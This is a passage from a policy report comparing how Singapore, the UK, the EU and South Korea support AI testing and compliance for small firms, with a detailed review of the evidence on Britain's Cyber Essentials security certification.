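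Testing Changi Airport's public chatbot took more work. The AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes tests by two firms. Paris-based PRISM Eval sent the chatbot about 27,000 hostile prompts, while San Francisco-based Guardrails AI simulated about 100 ordinary conversations on each topic to look for false answers and needless refusals. PRISM Eval's part alone took about 50 hours each from the tester and the airport, plus about a week from the chatbot's developer. There was no accepted threshold for how well a public chatbot should resist attack, so the airport had to judge the results by its own standards.

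Singapore has proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red-teaming that would build on AI Verify and the Starter Kit. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes the standard as a way to make results easier to reproduce and compare.

### Refunding part of the tester's fee

IMDA and the foundation do not charge for guidance or introductions, but a tester may charge the firm. In its guide for applicants, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), IMDA wrote that it was working towards refunding part of that fee to the deploying firm. One condition would be that the testing is done in Singapore. The guide gives no amount or start date, and as of December 2026, IMDA does not appear to have published either or announced any payment.

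A refund of the tester's fee would cover only part of the cost of a test. If everyone's time in the PRISM Eval test were worth $100 an hour, the tester's 50 hours would cost $5,000, and the 90 hours spent by the airport and the developer would cost another $9,000. If IMDA refunded half the fee, it would pay $2,500 of the $14,000 total, or 18%. A small firm might find it harder to spare staff time than money.

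The refund could also pay for tests that firms would otherwise have received for free. IMDA's guide warns that testers may want to charge, particularly if they have already done a free test in the programme. Some evidently worked for free, perhaps because a published case study with a well-known client is good advertising. These testers might start charging if the government would refund part of the fee.

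Testers could also capture part of the refund by raising their prices, as an AI provider can in the economic models. This is easier when there are few testers. The requirement to test in Singapore, which IMDA includes because it wants a local testing industry, would limit firms' choices further.

### Accrediting the testers

Even a firm with money to spend may not know which tester to hire. In May 2026, Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, said that the government wants firms to test properly, but that their natural response is "who can I trust as a tester?" (quoted by Md Nur in *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them*). Buyers cannot easily tell a careful test from a superficial one, since both may turn up no problems. Buyers who can't tell the difference have little reason to pay more for a careful test.

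The AI Verify Foundation's AI Tester Accreditation Programme accredits firms that test AI systems. It assesses their technical skill against guidelines such as the Starter Kit. Firms must also show a track record, sound finances and enough capacity, and commit to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The first five firms accredited, in October 2026, were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had been testers in the 2025 pilot.

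Each firm is accredited only for certain kinds of testing. Accreditation does not guarantee that an application is safe, and a test result applies only to the application as it was when tested. If the travel agency's provider updated the underlying model a week later, the result would not cover the new version.

Accreditation would make a subsidy easier to run. A government that gave firms vouchers for testing would need a list of testers who could accept them, and Singapore now has one. But accreditation does not make testing cheaper, and a short list of approved firms could raise prices.

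### Britain's view of the market

DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out the UK government's plans and treats assurance mainly as an industry with room to grow. The department counted 524 companies in the UK market, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, and estimated that this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell. That would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years, so the estimate is better read as an ambition than a forecast.

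Independent testers make up only a small part of this market, and the department found that they face many barriers. The roadmap's remedies include funding new methods, developing a profession of AI assurance, training people for it and drawing up guidelines on sharing information. Testers need information about the systems they test, and companies may hesitate to reveal it. Singapore's pilot had the same problem in five of its 17 cases, where confidentiality, privacy or security limited the work.

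The roadmap also covered how buyers could recognise a good tester. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, an article from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, explains the drawbacks of two options. The cost of certification can keep firms out, and its standards could soon be out of date. Accreditation by the UK Accreditation Service, the national body that checks certifiers and laboratories, would also depend on technical standards. Singapore has avoided some of this difficulty by using a guide that IMDA can revise and making firms renew every year.

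In 2025, the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) was already preparing to accredit companies that certify other firms' systems for managing AI. Seven companies were close to completing the process and 12 more were applying. A certificate would show that the travel agency had a procedure for testing its chatbot, but not how many refund questions the chatbot got wrong.

### The innovation fund and Inspect

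The roadmap announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for research, pilot projects and prototypes. According to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in its AI policy database, the fund will favour methods that can work on a large scale and adapt to highly capable AI systems, and will focus on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy. The government may also use the fund to try out new assurance methods at its AI Adoption Hubs.

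The OECD's entry, last updated in July 2026, still described the spending in the future tense and named no recipients. The fund appears to have announced no awards by December, fifteen months after the roadmap. The government that published the roadmap has since left office, which may have contributed to the delay.

The UK AI Security Institute developed Inspect, free software for evaluating AI models. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that the institute made it available internationally so that others could adopt the same safety tests. Users supply a set of tasks, a method for putting them to the model and a method for scoring the answers. Inspect suits researchers and engineers who can write Python, and a large AI company can use it as easily as a start-up can. A dental practice with no programmer could get the software for free but would need technical help to use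 it.

### Buying tests or inventing them

Singapore's planned refund would help firms buy existing tests, while Britain's fund is for inventing better ones. If each government had £11 million and a tester charged £10,000, Singapore could pay half the fee for 2,200 tests. Britain's fund might produce nothing that anyone uses, but if it produced a method that cut the fee by £5,000, it would save £11 million once 2,200 firms had used the method, and another £5,000 with each later test.

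Whether refunds or research is the better choice depends on why firms don't test. If good tests exist but cost too much, a refund works quickly, provided there are enough testers. If testing takes too many hours of expert time, a refund only shifts the cost to taxpayers, while research is more likely to reduce it.

Singapore's pilot gives some support to the second explanation. The charges for running AI models were apparently small, and participants spent their time choosing risks, preparing data and checking the automated judges. Participants asked for more automation, and in the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval complained about the cost and complexity of testing for organisations without deep expertise or large security budgets. Miailhe sells automated tests and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the hours in the case studies also support it.

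The British fund, however, prioritises methods for highly capable AI, and these methods may be of little use to a firm with a simple chatbot. To help such a firm, the fund would have to support dull projects, such as a shared set of test questions for travel agencies. Such projects may not look innovative enough to win a grant.

### Cheaper AI for small firms, without the tests

The UK's newest programme, the SME Technology Adoption Accelerator, does aim at small firms. Announced on 1 December 2026, it is the partnership with 17 technology and finance companies mentioned at the start. The companies provide the discounts and training themselves, so it is not a public subsidy in the usual sense. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade lists offers including 95% off Xero's accounting software for six months, 75% off Intuit's QuickBooks for a year and six more months of free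 ChatGPT Enterprise for participants in an eBay programme.

The scheme does not appear to include any evaluation software, guardrail or monitoring tool for AI. The closest offerings are security checks from Microsoft, cybersecurity advice from BT and a free online cybersecurity academy from Mastercard. These could help a firm protect its accounts from criminals, but not measure how often its chatbot gives customers the wrong answer.

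BT is also offering six months' half-price use of its AI Receptionist, which answers customers' calls at any hour. The dental practice could have the system talking to patients within days, but it would have to find its own way to test what the system tells them. A scheme that makes AI cheaper but not testing will probably increase the number of untested systems in use.

Research reported in *BT and Small Business Britain extend AI push as accelerator launches* (Young, 2026) found fears about AI security among small firms. The government's direct help with security is for computers and networks in general. It includes a free toolkit from the National Cyber Security Centre and the discount on Cyber Essentials, which *UK Gov Offers SMEs 75% Cyber Essentials Discount* (DIGIT, 2026) reported would come with free expert guidance.

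Adding AI tests to the accelerator would cost little compared with setting up a new programme. Each company that offers a discounted chatbot or virtual receptionist could include test questions and a page of instructions. The seller knows the product's usual faults and could write one set of questions for all its customers, but it would have a reason to leave out questions that would make the product look bad.

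### What the programmes have measured

| Programme | Who receives the help | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Starter Kit | Any firm that tests an AI application | More than 60 companies gave feedback |
| Pilot and Sandbox | Deploying firms and testers | 30 applications tested by May 2026 |
| Tester accreditation | Testing firms | 5 accredited by October 2026 |
| AI Assurance Innovation Fund | Developers of testing methods | £11 million budget |
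| SME Technology Adoption Accelerator | Small firms | Aims to help tens of thousands of firms |

These figures count participants and money. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* (2025) likewise described the pilot in terms of its scale, with more than 33 companies, 10 industries and hundreds of hours of work. No published evaluation of any of these programmes appears to show that they lead firms to test more, fix more faults or have fewer accidents.

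Such an evaluation would be difficult in Singapore because IMDA chose at the beginning not to ask for the pilot's test results, and Sandbox results go to IMDA or another regulator only by agreement. Firms might not volunteer if a regulator could see every failure. But without the results, IMDA cannot know how many faults the testers found or whether anyone fixed them.

The airport project shows that a suitable measurement is possible. PRISM Eval planned to test the chatbot, allow time for improvements and then test it again. Comparing the two tests would show whether the chatbot had become safer, though the case study does not include the scores. If every Sandbox participant did the same, the foundation could publish the average improvement without naming any firm.

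The average improvement among participating firms would still include changes they would have made without the programme. Changi General Hospital, for example, was already scoring its summaries when it joined, so the pilot improved on testing it already did. The programme could have a larger effect on firms that had never tested anything, but it has attracted few of them. To measure that effect, IMDA could accept applications from ordinary small businesses, choose participants by lottery, and test the chatbots of both the chosen and the unchosen applicants a year later.

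## The European Union and South Korea: legal duties with help for small firms

Singapore and the United Kingdom offer help with testing but do not require companies to test. The European Union and South Korea have each passed a law that places duties on companies making or using AI and promises help to small ones. The European law, the AI Act of 2024, is more detailed. Lawmakers changed parts of it in 2026, before its heaviest duties took effect.

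### Who has duties under the AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" uses and places few requirements on the rest. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan.

Most duties fall on what the Act calls the provider, the company that sells such a system under its own name, even if someone else trained the underlying model. A start-up that sells recruitment software built on a rented model is a provider. It must manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and security (Articles 9 to 15). It also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its product (Article 17).

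These duties cover much the same things as the basic set of safety tools, but they don't apply to most small firms. The travel agency's chatbot, for example, would not count as high-risk, so the agency would not have to test whether the chatbot gives the right refund date. If the agency were in the EU, its customers would still have to be told that they were talking to a machine, and its staff would need some training in AI.

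### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance harder than expected. The dates below come mostly from the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the date for Article 62 comes from the institute's *Article 62*.

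| Provision | Start | Applies in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring (Article 5) | February 2025 | Yes |
| Measures to improve staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | February 2025, eased in July 2026 | Yes |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Yes |
| Transparency about chatbots and AI-generated content (Article 50) | August 2026 | Yes |
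| Training, advice and lower assessment fees for small firms (Article 62) | August 2026 | Yes |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent (Article 5) | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| A regulatory sandbox in every country (Article 57) | By August 2027 | Only where one has opened |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment | December 2027 | No |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as toys | August 2028 | No |

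Small firms are therefore entitled to help with high-risk duties that they do not yet have. Some may not have them for years. Under Article 111, a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, so a start-up that launches in November 2027 could avoid them for as long as it leaves the design alone. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.)

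*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real. ACT, a trade group for small technology firms, welcomes the simpler paperwork in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) but points out that a later deadline doesn't make compliance cheaper. ACT had also asked for practical tools and templates, and says the promised information platform is not yet the toolkit it wanted.

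The EU's newest ban, on AI "nudification" apps, comes closest to requiring a basic safety tool. It has applied since 2 December, according to EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps comes into force* (2026). A company may not sell an image generator that could easily produce nudified pictures unless it has reasonable safeguards to prevent them. Lawmakers give guardrails, content filters and ways to detect abuse as examples.

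### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company develops and tests an AI system with advice from the authority that enforces the law. It works roughly as follows:

1. The company applies, and the authority has to answer within three months.
2. The two agree on a plan for what the company will test, and for how long.
3. The company develops and tests the system, sometimes with real users, while the authority advises on unclear legal questions.
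4. The authority writes an exit report on the activities and results.

The European Commission's *Article 58* makes access free for small and medium firms, apart from exceptional costs. Detailed rules followed in November 2026, and Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on a Norwegian legal website, reproduces the reasoning behind them. Authorities may charge larger companies what the service costs, and they must tell small ones about any exceptional costs in advance. A participant that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the Act.

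A company that completes the trial must still show that its system complies with the law. The exit report can speed up an assessment, but it does not create a presumption of compliance. When choosing participants, authorities may also consider how novel a system is and how much they would learn from it. A start-up with recruitment software similar to products already tested might therefore not get a place. Singapore's voluntary sandbox has the same limit.

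Most countries were slow to set up their sandboxes. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain had a sandbox running, five countries were building one, and 16 had not announced any plans. Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems. The original deadline for every country was August 2026, but the amendment postponed it by a year.

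### Testing facilities and cheaper assessments

In 2023, the Commission and member states also launched four AI testing and experimentation facilities, for manufacturing, health care, farming and smart cities. The EU and national governments jointly fund them, with a combined budget of about €220 million over five years. Article 58 requires authorities to direct small firms in a sandbox to these facilities where relevant.

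The budget works out at €44 million a year. If an average test cost the public €20,000 (an invented figure), that would pay for 2,200 tests a year, but much of the money goes on equipment and staff before any testing starts. The facilities are most useful for products that need physical trials, such as robots, medical devices and farm machines. They are less useful to a start-up with recruitment software, which needs realistic job applications and someone who can judge the results, because a hall for testing robots doesn't provide these.

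Small firms are also entitled to lower fees when an outside body assesses their system. The European Commission's *Article 62* requires a reduction in proportion to the firm's size and market, but sets no percentage and provides no public money to cover it. The assessors may therefore recover the discount by charging larger customers more.

Few small firms will benefit from the reduced fees, because most high-risk systems do not need an outside assessment. Under the amended Act, outside bodies can assess only AI in regulated products and biometric systems such as face recognition. A firm that makes recruitment software, for example, assesses its own product and pays no assessment fee. Firms that do need an assessor may have trouble finding one, since ACT warns that too few bodies are approved to do the work.

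### What compliance costs

Cost estimates for one high-risk system differ by a factor of ten. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the Commission's estimate as €23,850 to €40,400. ACT says the Commission's impact assessments put the cost in the hundreds of thousands of euros.

Much of the gap goes back to a study that the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a research institute in Brussels, and two consultancies carried out for the Commission in 2021. They estimated the yearly cost of five requirements:

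| Requirement | Cost per system per year |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Total | €29,277 |

*EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) still cited this total, in rounded form, in October 2026. The total is for a system that cost €170,000 to develop and a company that did none of this work before. A company that already tests its software and keeps records would pay less.

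The study estimated the cost of a quality management system separately, at €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, included this cost and concluded that complying with the Act could cost a small firm up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. Researchers at CEPS objected that many companies already have such a system and would not have to build one from scratch.

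Both sides have a point. A medical software company probably already has a quality system because other laws require one, but a recruitment start-up probably doesn't. The cost per product also depends on how many products share the system, and a start-up often has only one. All these figures are forecasts based on a 2021 draft of the law, and companies will not have actual costs to compare them with until closer to December 2027.

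### One firm's bill

The table below shows the first-year bill for a hypothetical recruitment start-up with 20 employees, €2 million in annual revenue and no quality system. It uses rounded CEPS figures, with the low estimate for the quality system. The other amounts are invented, including €15,000 of legal advice that the sandbox replaces, a €20,000 outside test at half price, and €10,000 of staff time spent in the sandbox. The table also assumes that simplified rules halve the cost of documentation and of the quality system.

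| Item | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Five yearly requirements | €29,300 | €27,100 |
| Quality management system | €193,000 | €96,500 |
| Legal advice | €15,000 | €0 |
| Outside test | €20,000 | €10,000 |
| Staff time in the sandbox | €0 | €10,000 |
| Assessment fee | €0 | €0 |
| Total | €257,300 | €143,600 |

The help cuts the bill from 13% of revenue to 7%. But €96,500 of the €113,700 saved comes from simplifying the quality system, which is a lighter duty rather than a subsidy. The amended Article 63 extends the option of a simplified system from the smallest companies to all small and medium firms that have no partner or linked companies. How much it saves depends on Commission guidelines, which must not reduce the level of protection. If the start-up already had a quality system, its bill would fall only from €64,300 to €47,100.

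### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI or "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used in hiring, loan decisions and medical devices. Companies that provide high-impact AI also have to manage risks, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records of these measures.

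Outside testing is voluntary. Under Article 30, the science ministry may support verification and certification, for example by publishing guidelines, funding research and training specialists. It may also give small firms information, administrative help and money to get their systems certified. Companies should "endeavour" to obtain certification before they offer high-impact AI, and public bodies that buy such AI must give priority to certified products.

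This creates demand through public purchasing. A company that sells medical software to public hospitals has a commercial reason to seek a certificate. One that sells to private clinics has much less reason, and a travel agency with a chatbot has almost none.

The ministry may provide financial support but doesn't have to, and the Act sets no amount, percentage or number of firms. A small company therefore cannot tell from the law how much of a certificate's price the ministry would cover, if any. Any figure for payments since January would have to come from the ministry's accounts. The penalties are also mild, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000) and a government promise not to impose fines for at least the first year.

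### Why a duty and a subsidy might work together

A subsidy alone does little for a firm that sees no reason to test its AI. Combining it with a legal duty would give the firm a reason. For example, if the measures save the recruitment start-up itself nothing, it would not spend €143,600 on them without a duty, even with all the help in the table.

Under the legal duty, a small firm that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined at most 3% of revenue, or €60,000 here, which is less than the cost of complying. The larger threat is that the authority can take the product off the market. If withdrawal would cost the firm another €2 million and the chance of getting caught is 10%, the expected loss is €206,000. This is less than the full compliance cost of €257,300 but more than the reduced cost of €143,600, so the firm complies only if it both faces the duty and gets the help.

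Adding a subsidy to the legal duty changes whether the firm complies only if its chance of getting caught is between about 7% and 12%. Below that range, the firm ignores the law even with the subsidy, and above it, the firm would comply anyway, so the subsidy only saves it money. The case for combining the two therefore depends on how often authorities inspect, and the evidence on that comes from older fields such as workplace safety.

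The participation figures cannot settle the question. Spain's sandbox started with 12 systems under a law that imposes duties, while Singapore's programme tested 30 applications with no such duties in place. But authorities choose the participants in both, so the numbers partly reflect how many places were available. The Spanish companies also joined before the high-risk duties applied, though perhaps only because they expected them.

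### Paying for paperwork

The main objection to subsidising compliance is that a firm may spend the money on satisfying the inspector rather than on making its product safer. The recruitment start-up could use public money to write an excellent description of how it tests for bias, run the test once and leave the software unchanged.

The cost estimates give some idea of how large this problem might be. Documents and information for users make up 27% of the cost of the five yearly requirements, and most of the rest is for accuracy and human oversight, which can make a system safer directly. But the quality management system makes up 75% of the start-up's first-year bill without help. Good procedures can lead to better testing, but a firm can also buy templates and not use them.

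The Act makes this easier by requiring "appropriate" accuracy without setting a number. The delayed technical standards were supposed to make such requirements more concrete. Until they do, an assessor can more easily check that a firm chose a target and recorded the result than judge whether the target was good enough.

Some of the help also benefits firms that don't receive it directly. Spain's authority drew on the first 12 systems in its sandbox to publish compliance guidelines in December 2025, which any company can read. Their value depends on whether they show firms how to find faults in their systems or only how to fill in the forms.

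Paperwork is less of a problem when an authority can observe the result directly. To check an image generator under the new ban, an inspector can upload a photograph of a consenting colleague and try to generate a nude image from it. If the generator produces one, the company's documents will be a weak defence.

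## Cyber Essentials: a basic security standard for British firms

The closest existing model for a basic set of AI safety tools is Cyber Essentials, a short list of computer-security requirements that the British government recommends to organisations of every size. An organisation that meets them can get a certificate. Most firms don't have to take part, but some public contracts require the certificate. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, owns the scheme, and the company IASME runs it through more than 340 licensed certification bodies. The scheme began in June 2014, so there is more than a decade of evidence about who joins and why.

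### The five controls

- Firewalls: a firewall blocks connections from the internet except to services that the firm needs and has secured.
- Secure configuration: the firm sets up each device to run only the services it needs, which leaves an attacker fewer weaknesses to try.
- User access control: each account belongs to an authorised person and opens only the programs and data that the person's job requires.
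- Malware protection: the firm's devices refuse to run known malicious programs and other untrusted software.
- Security update management: the firm installs the updates that fix known weaknesses in its devices and software.

The designers had in mind an attacker on the internet using publicly known tools. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* says that experts suggested many additional controls, but each would have made the scheme harder and more expensive for organisations. Anyone drawing up a basic list for AI would face the same choice between a thorough list and one that a twelve-person firm could complete.

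### Certificates and prices

For the basic certificate, a firm answers an online questionnaire, someone at board level signs it, and an assessor reviews the answers. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the firm's systems. Both certificates last a year.

Before tax, the basic certificate costs £320 for a firm with up to nine employees, £440 for one with 10 to 49 and £500 for one with 50 to 249, according to EconoTimes. Meeting the requirements usually costs much more than the fee. Pye Tait Consulting's *Process Evaluation of the Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2023) put the average total spend at £4,941, including consultants and changes to hardware and software.

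In November 2026, the government began paying part of the fee for smaller firms. DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) announced a 75% discount, which would cut the travel agency's fee from £440 to £110. The agency would probably spend less than the average on the whole process, but even if it spent £2,000, the discount would cover only about a sixth of that.

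The discount comes from a £2.4 million fund, which the government expects to help about 6,000 firms by March 2027. *UK SMEs offered 75% discount on Cyber Essentials certification* (Chapman, 2026) reported that the money is available first come, first served to firms that have not held the certificate in the past four years. Organisations took out 6,178 new certificates between October 2025 and March 2026, when there was no such discount. Some of those organisations were too large to qualify, but most of the money could still go to firms that would have paid the full price.

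A second, more generous grant provides up to £7 million until March 2029 to certify about 8,000 small and medium suppliers for free, and some of them will also get an adviser. That is about £875 per firm, which leaves between £375 and £555 for advice after the certification fee. The advice may be worth more than the discount to a firm where nobody understands firewalls.

### Lancaster University's test

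Such, Ciholas and colleagues, in *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, tested whether the five controls would stop the attacks they were designed for. The research began at Lancaster University, with government funding, and had four steps:

1. The team drew 200 software vulnerabilities at random from the 10,488 that a public database had recorded over two years.
2. It studied the networks of four small and medium firms: a finance company, a scientific services company, a web developer and a hotel.
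3. It worked out which vulnerabilities applied to each firm. At least one firm was exposed to 137 of the 200.
4. Two researchers independently judged whether the controls would have dealt with each one.

The controls would have dealt fully with 95 of the 137 vulnerabilities (69%) and partly with 40 (29%). They would not have dealt with the other two (1.5%), because the flaw was in a product that nobody could repair. The government often cites a figure of 99% from this research, apparently by adding the full and partial results.

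The researchers reviewed documents and settings and interviewed staff at the four firms. They didn't carry out live attacks, which might have disrupted the businesses. They also assumed that each firm would follow the controls almost perfectly, including installing every update on time, although firms often don't do this in practice.

The test also left out phishing, dishonest employees and attacks aimed at a particular firm. The government's overview, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, claims protection against "almost all cyber threats", but Such and colleagues tested only one class of threat.

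### What certificate holders report

The government hired Pye Tait Consulting, a research company, to evaluate the scheme twice. The first evaluation, in 2023, looked at how the scheme worked in practice. It surveyed 528 organisations with a certificate, 47 that had let theirs lapse, 74 that had never taken part, and 95 certification bodies. Most current and former holders (62%) found the controls easy to meet. Among the former holders, of which there were only 47, the most common reasons they gave for leaving were the difficulty of keeping up with changes to the controls (28%, or about 13 organisations), the expense (23%) and the time (19%).

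The second study, DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Of the current and former holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and 85% said the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks. About three quarters had also taken precautions beyond the five controls.

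These answers are opinions, and people who have paid for a certificate may be inclined to believe it works. Organisations without one reported similarly high understanding and confidence. The evaluators attributed this to overconfidence among organisations that had never checked their defences. That is plausible, but it would make confidence a poor measure of security for either group. The evaluators did not try to count successful attacks, because attacks are infrequent and firms may not disclose them.

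The two groups were also hard to compare. Certification bodies passed the survey link to their own customers, though some may not have done so. For the other group, interviewers telephoned 8,845 organisations and got 491 responses (6%). The evaluators adjusted the results for size and nation but did not match organisations on anything else. They had considered a better design, surveying firms before and after certification, but chose a faster one.

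The finding that most weakens the case for a subsidy is that certificate holders thought it highly likely they would have put the controls in place anyway. If they were right, the certificate mostly gave them proof of security they already had or would have had. The evaluators again suspected overconfidence, since some holders said in interviews that the process had exposed weaknesses they had not known about. Nobody checked the same firms' systems before and after certification, so the evaluation cannot show whether the holders were right.

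### Fewer insurance claims

The government's most prominent evidence comes from insurance:

- NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) reported that certified small and medium firms were 60% less likely to need to make a claim.
- The agency's 2023 review, as DSIT summarises it, suggested that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims. The comparison was with organisations that had the same insurance policy but no certificate, using claims from 2022.
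- In October 2024, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, raised the figure to 92%. Clark, in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, compared certified organisations with "those without it" but did not say whether they had the same policy, or were similar in size or industry.

Clark told the audience that the government could now prove the scheme improved security. The insurance figures do not prove this, because the certified firms chose to take part. Suppose that each year 100 of every 10,000 uncertified firms make a claim, compared with 8 of every 10,000 certified firms, which is 92% fewer. If the certified firms were already more careful, perhaps only 40 in 10,000 of them would have claimed without the scheme. Selection would then account for 60 of the difference of 92 claims, and the scheme would have prevented the other 32.

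Careful firms are probably more likely to get certified. Certificate holders rated their concern about falling victim to an attack at 5.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.7 for organisations that had never been certified. Certification may have caused some of that concern, but some of it probably existed beforehand.

Comparing holders of the same policy removes differences in cover, but not differences between the firms. Firms with a turnover below £20 million get free insurance with the certificate. They may forget to claim on a policy they never chose, while a firm that bought its policy may have done so because it expected to need it. If the figures include the free policies, this would widen the gap in claims between certified and uncertified firms without any improvement in security.

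The speed of the increase is another reason for caution. Between the first figure and the last, the claim rate of certified firms fell from 40% of the comparison group's rate to 8%, although the five controls stayed broadly the same. Much of this fall could be explained by changes in which firms were counted, changes in the method, or chance variation in a few claims. Clark's speech does not include the number of policies or claims, so readers cannot judge from it how much chance might have contributed.

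St James's Place, a wealth management company, required Cyber Essentials Plus across its network of partner businesses. It reported a fall of around 80% in security incidents, according to IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024). The requirement reduces the selection effect, because careless partners had to take part too. But there was no comparison group, so other changes over the same period could explain some of the fall.

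### Take-up

In January 2017, firms were obtaining about 500 certificates a month, an annual rate equal to roughly 0.1% of British businesses. By February 2024, 31,294 organisations held one, or about 0.6%. In the year to June 2026, certification bodies issued 46,245 basic certificates, equal to about 0.8% of the country's 5.5 million businesses.

Most of those businesses are people working alone. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), from a company that sells help with certification, therefore compares the certificates with the 1.4 million businesses that have employees:

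| Employees | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 10 to 49 | 5.2% | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| 50 to 249 | 17.6% | 20.2% | 23.8% |
| 250 or more | 40.4% | 45.6% | 51.6% |
| All employers | about 2.3% | 2.7% | 3.3% |

These shares are slightly too high because one organisation can hold several certificates. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) gives a larger total of 61,430, which counts organisations with Cyber Essentials Plus twice because they need the basic certificate first.

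Take-up is growing by about 20% a year. At that pace, it would take more than six years to reach 10% of employers. The scheme is open to everyone and cheapest for the smallest firms, yet a large employer is more than thirty times as likely to have a certificate as a firm with fewer than ten staff. Take-up of free or cheap AI safety tools could easily follow the same pattern.

Most firms renew their certification. CyberSmart calculates a renewal rate of between 85% and 90% by dividing each quarter's renewals by the certificates issued a year earlier. In DSIT's evaluation, 13% of the organisations that had never been certified had still used the scheme's published guidance to improve their security.

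### Is it value for money?

When the government marked the scheme's tenth anniversary in October 2024, a minister praised it, but The Record pointed out that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations were certified. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a security think tank, thought the results for certified organisations were promising. But with take-up so low, he said in RUSI's *Trickle-down cyber economics* (2024), it was hard to know whether the scheme was value for money.

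The government answered that the scheme works and more organisations should join. Clark hoped to increase membership by getting large companies to require it of their suppliers. The government also said, in DSIT's evaluation, that the scheme costs it very little because firms pay the fees themselves.

A scheme that costs taxpayers almost nothing can be worth running for 1% of firms. But Cyber Essentials no longer costs so little, now that the government subsidises certificates, and DSIT's case for its benefits rests largely on the opinions of certificate holders and the insurance figures.

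The government estimates that a significant cyberattack costs a business nearly £195,000 on average, though the estimate relies mainly on American data. At that cost, the new £2.4 million discount fund would roughly break even if it prevented 13 such attacks among its 6,000 firms. If each firm also spent £2,000 of its own money, the fund would have to prevent 74. Either number could be achievable, but attacks on small firms probably cost less than the average, and only attacks prevented at firms that would not have certified without the discount count towards the total.

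### When the government paid for everything

The NCSC has already tried a much larger subsidy. Its Funded Cyber Essentials Programme, which began in early 2023, helped organisations with fewer than 50 staff in high-risk fields get Cyber Essentials Plus for free. The first round was for charities and legal aid firms, which hold sensitive records and have little money. The second was for domestic abuse charities and legal aid firms. The third, in February 2024, helped small companies developing AI protect their computers, but did not test their models.

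According to IASME's *Helping vulnerable orgs 'slam the door shut' on most common cyber attacks* (2024), an adviser spent about 20 hours working remotely with each organisation in the third round to find and fix weaknesses, and then an assessor checked the controls. An organisation that could not reach the standard still got help with as many controls as possible and a list of what remained.

Innovate UK Business Connect's *NCSC Funded Cyber Essentials Programme* advertised a later round, which closed in March 2025, for AI, quantum computing and other new technologies. It warned that firms would have to buy any extra software or hardware themselves.

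IASME reported 369 approved applications in the first round and praise from some participants. Its review of 2023/24 counted 311 organisations that received support. The two numbers cover different periods, so dividing one by the other does not give a completion rate.

No published data appear to show how many funded organisations completed certification, how many renewed once they had to pay, or whether they had fewer attacks afterwards. The general renewal rate of 85% to 90% is a poor guide to theirs, because it comes mostly from organisations that also paid for their first certificate. In the 2023 evaluation, 45% of lapsed holders had left after one year, so funded organisations may be most likely to drop out at their first renewal.

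The renewal figure would be easy to produce, since IASME already keeps the certificate records. Measuring the effect on attacks would be harder, because it requires a comparison group, such as applicants who lost a lottery for places.

### Contracts and customers

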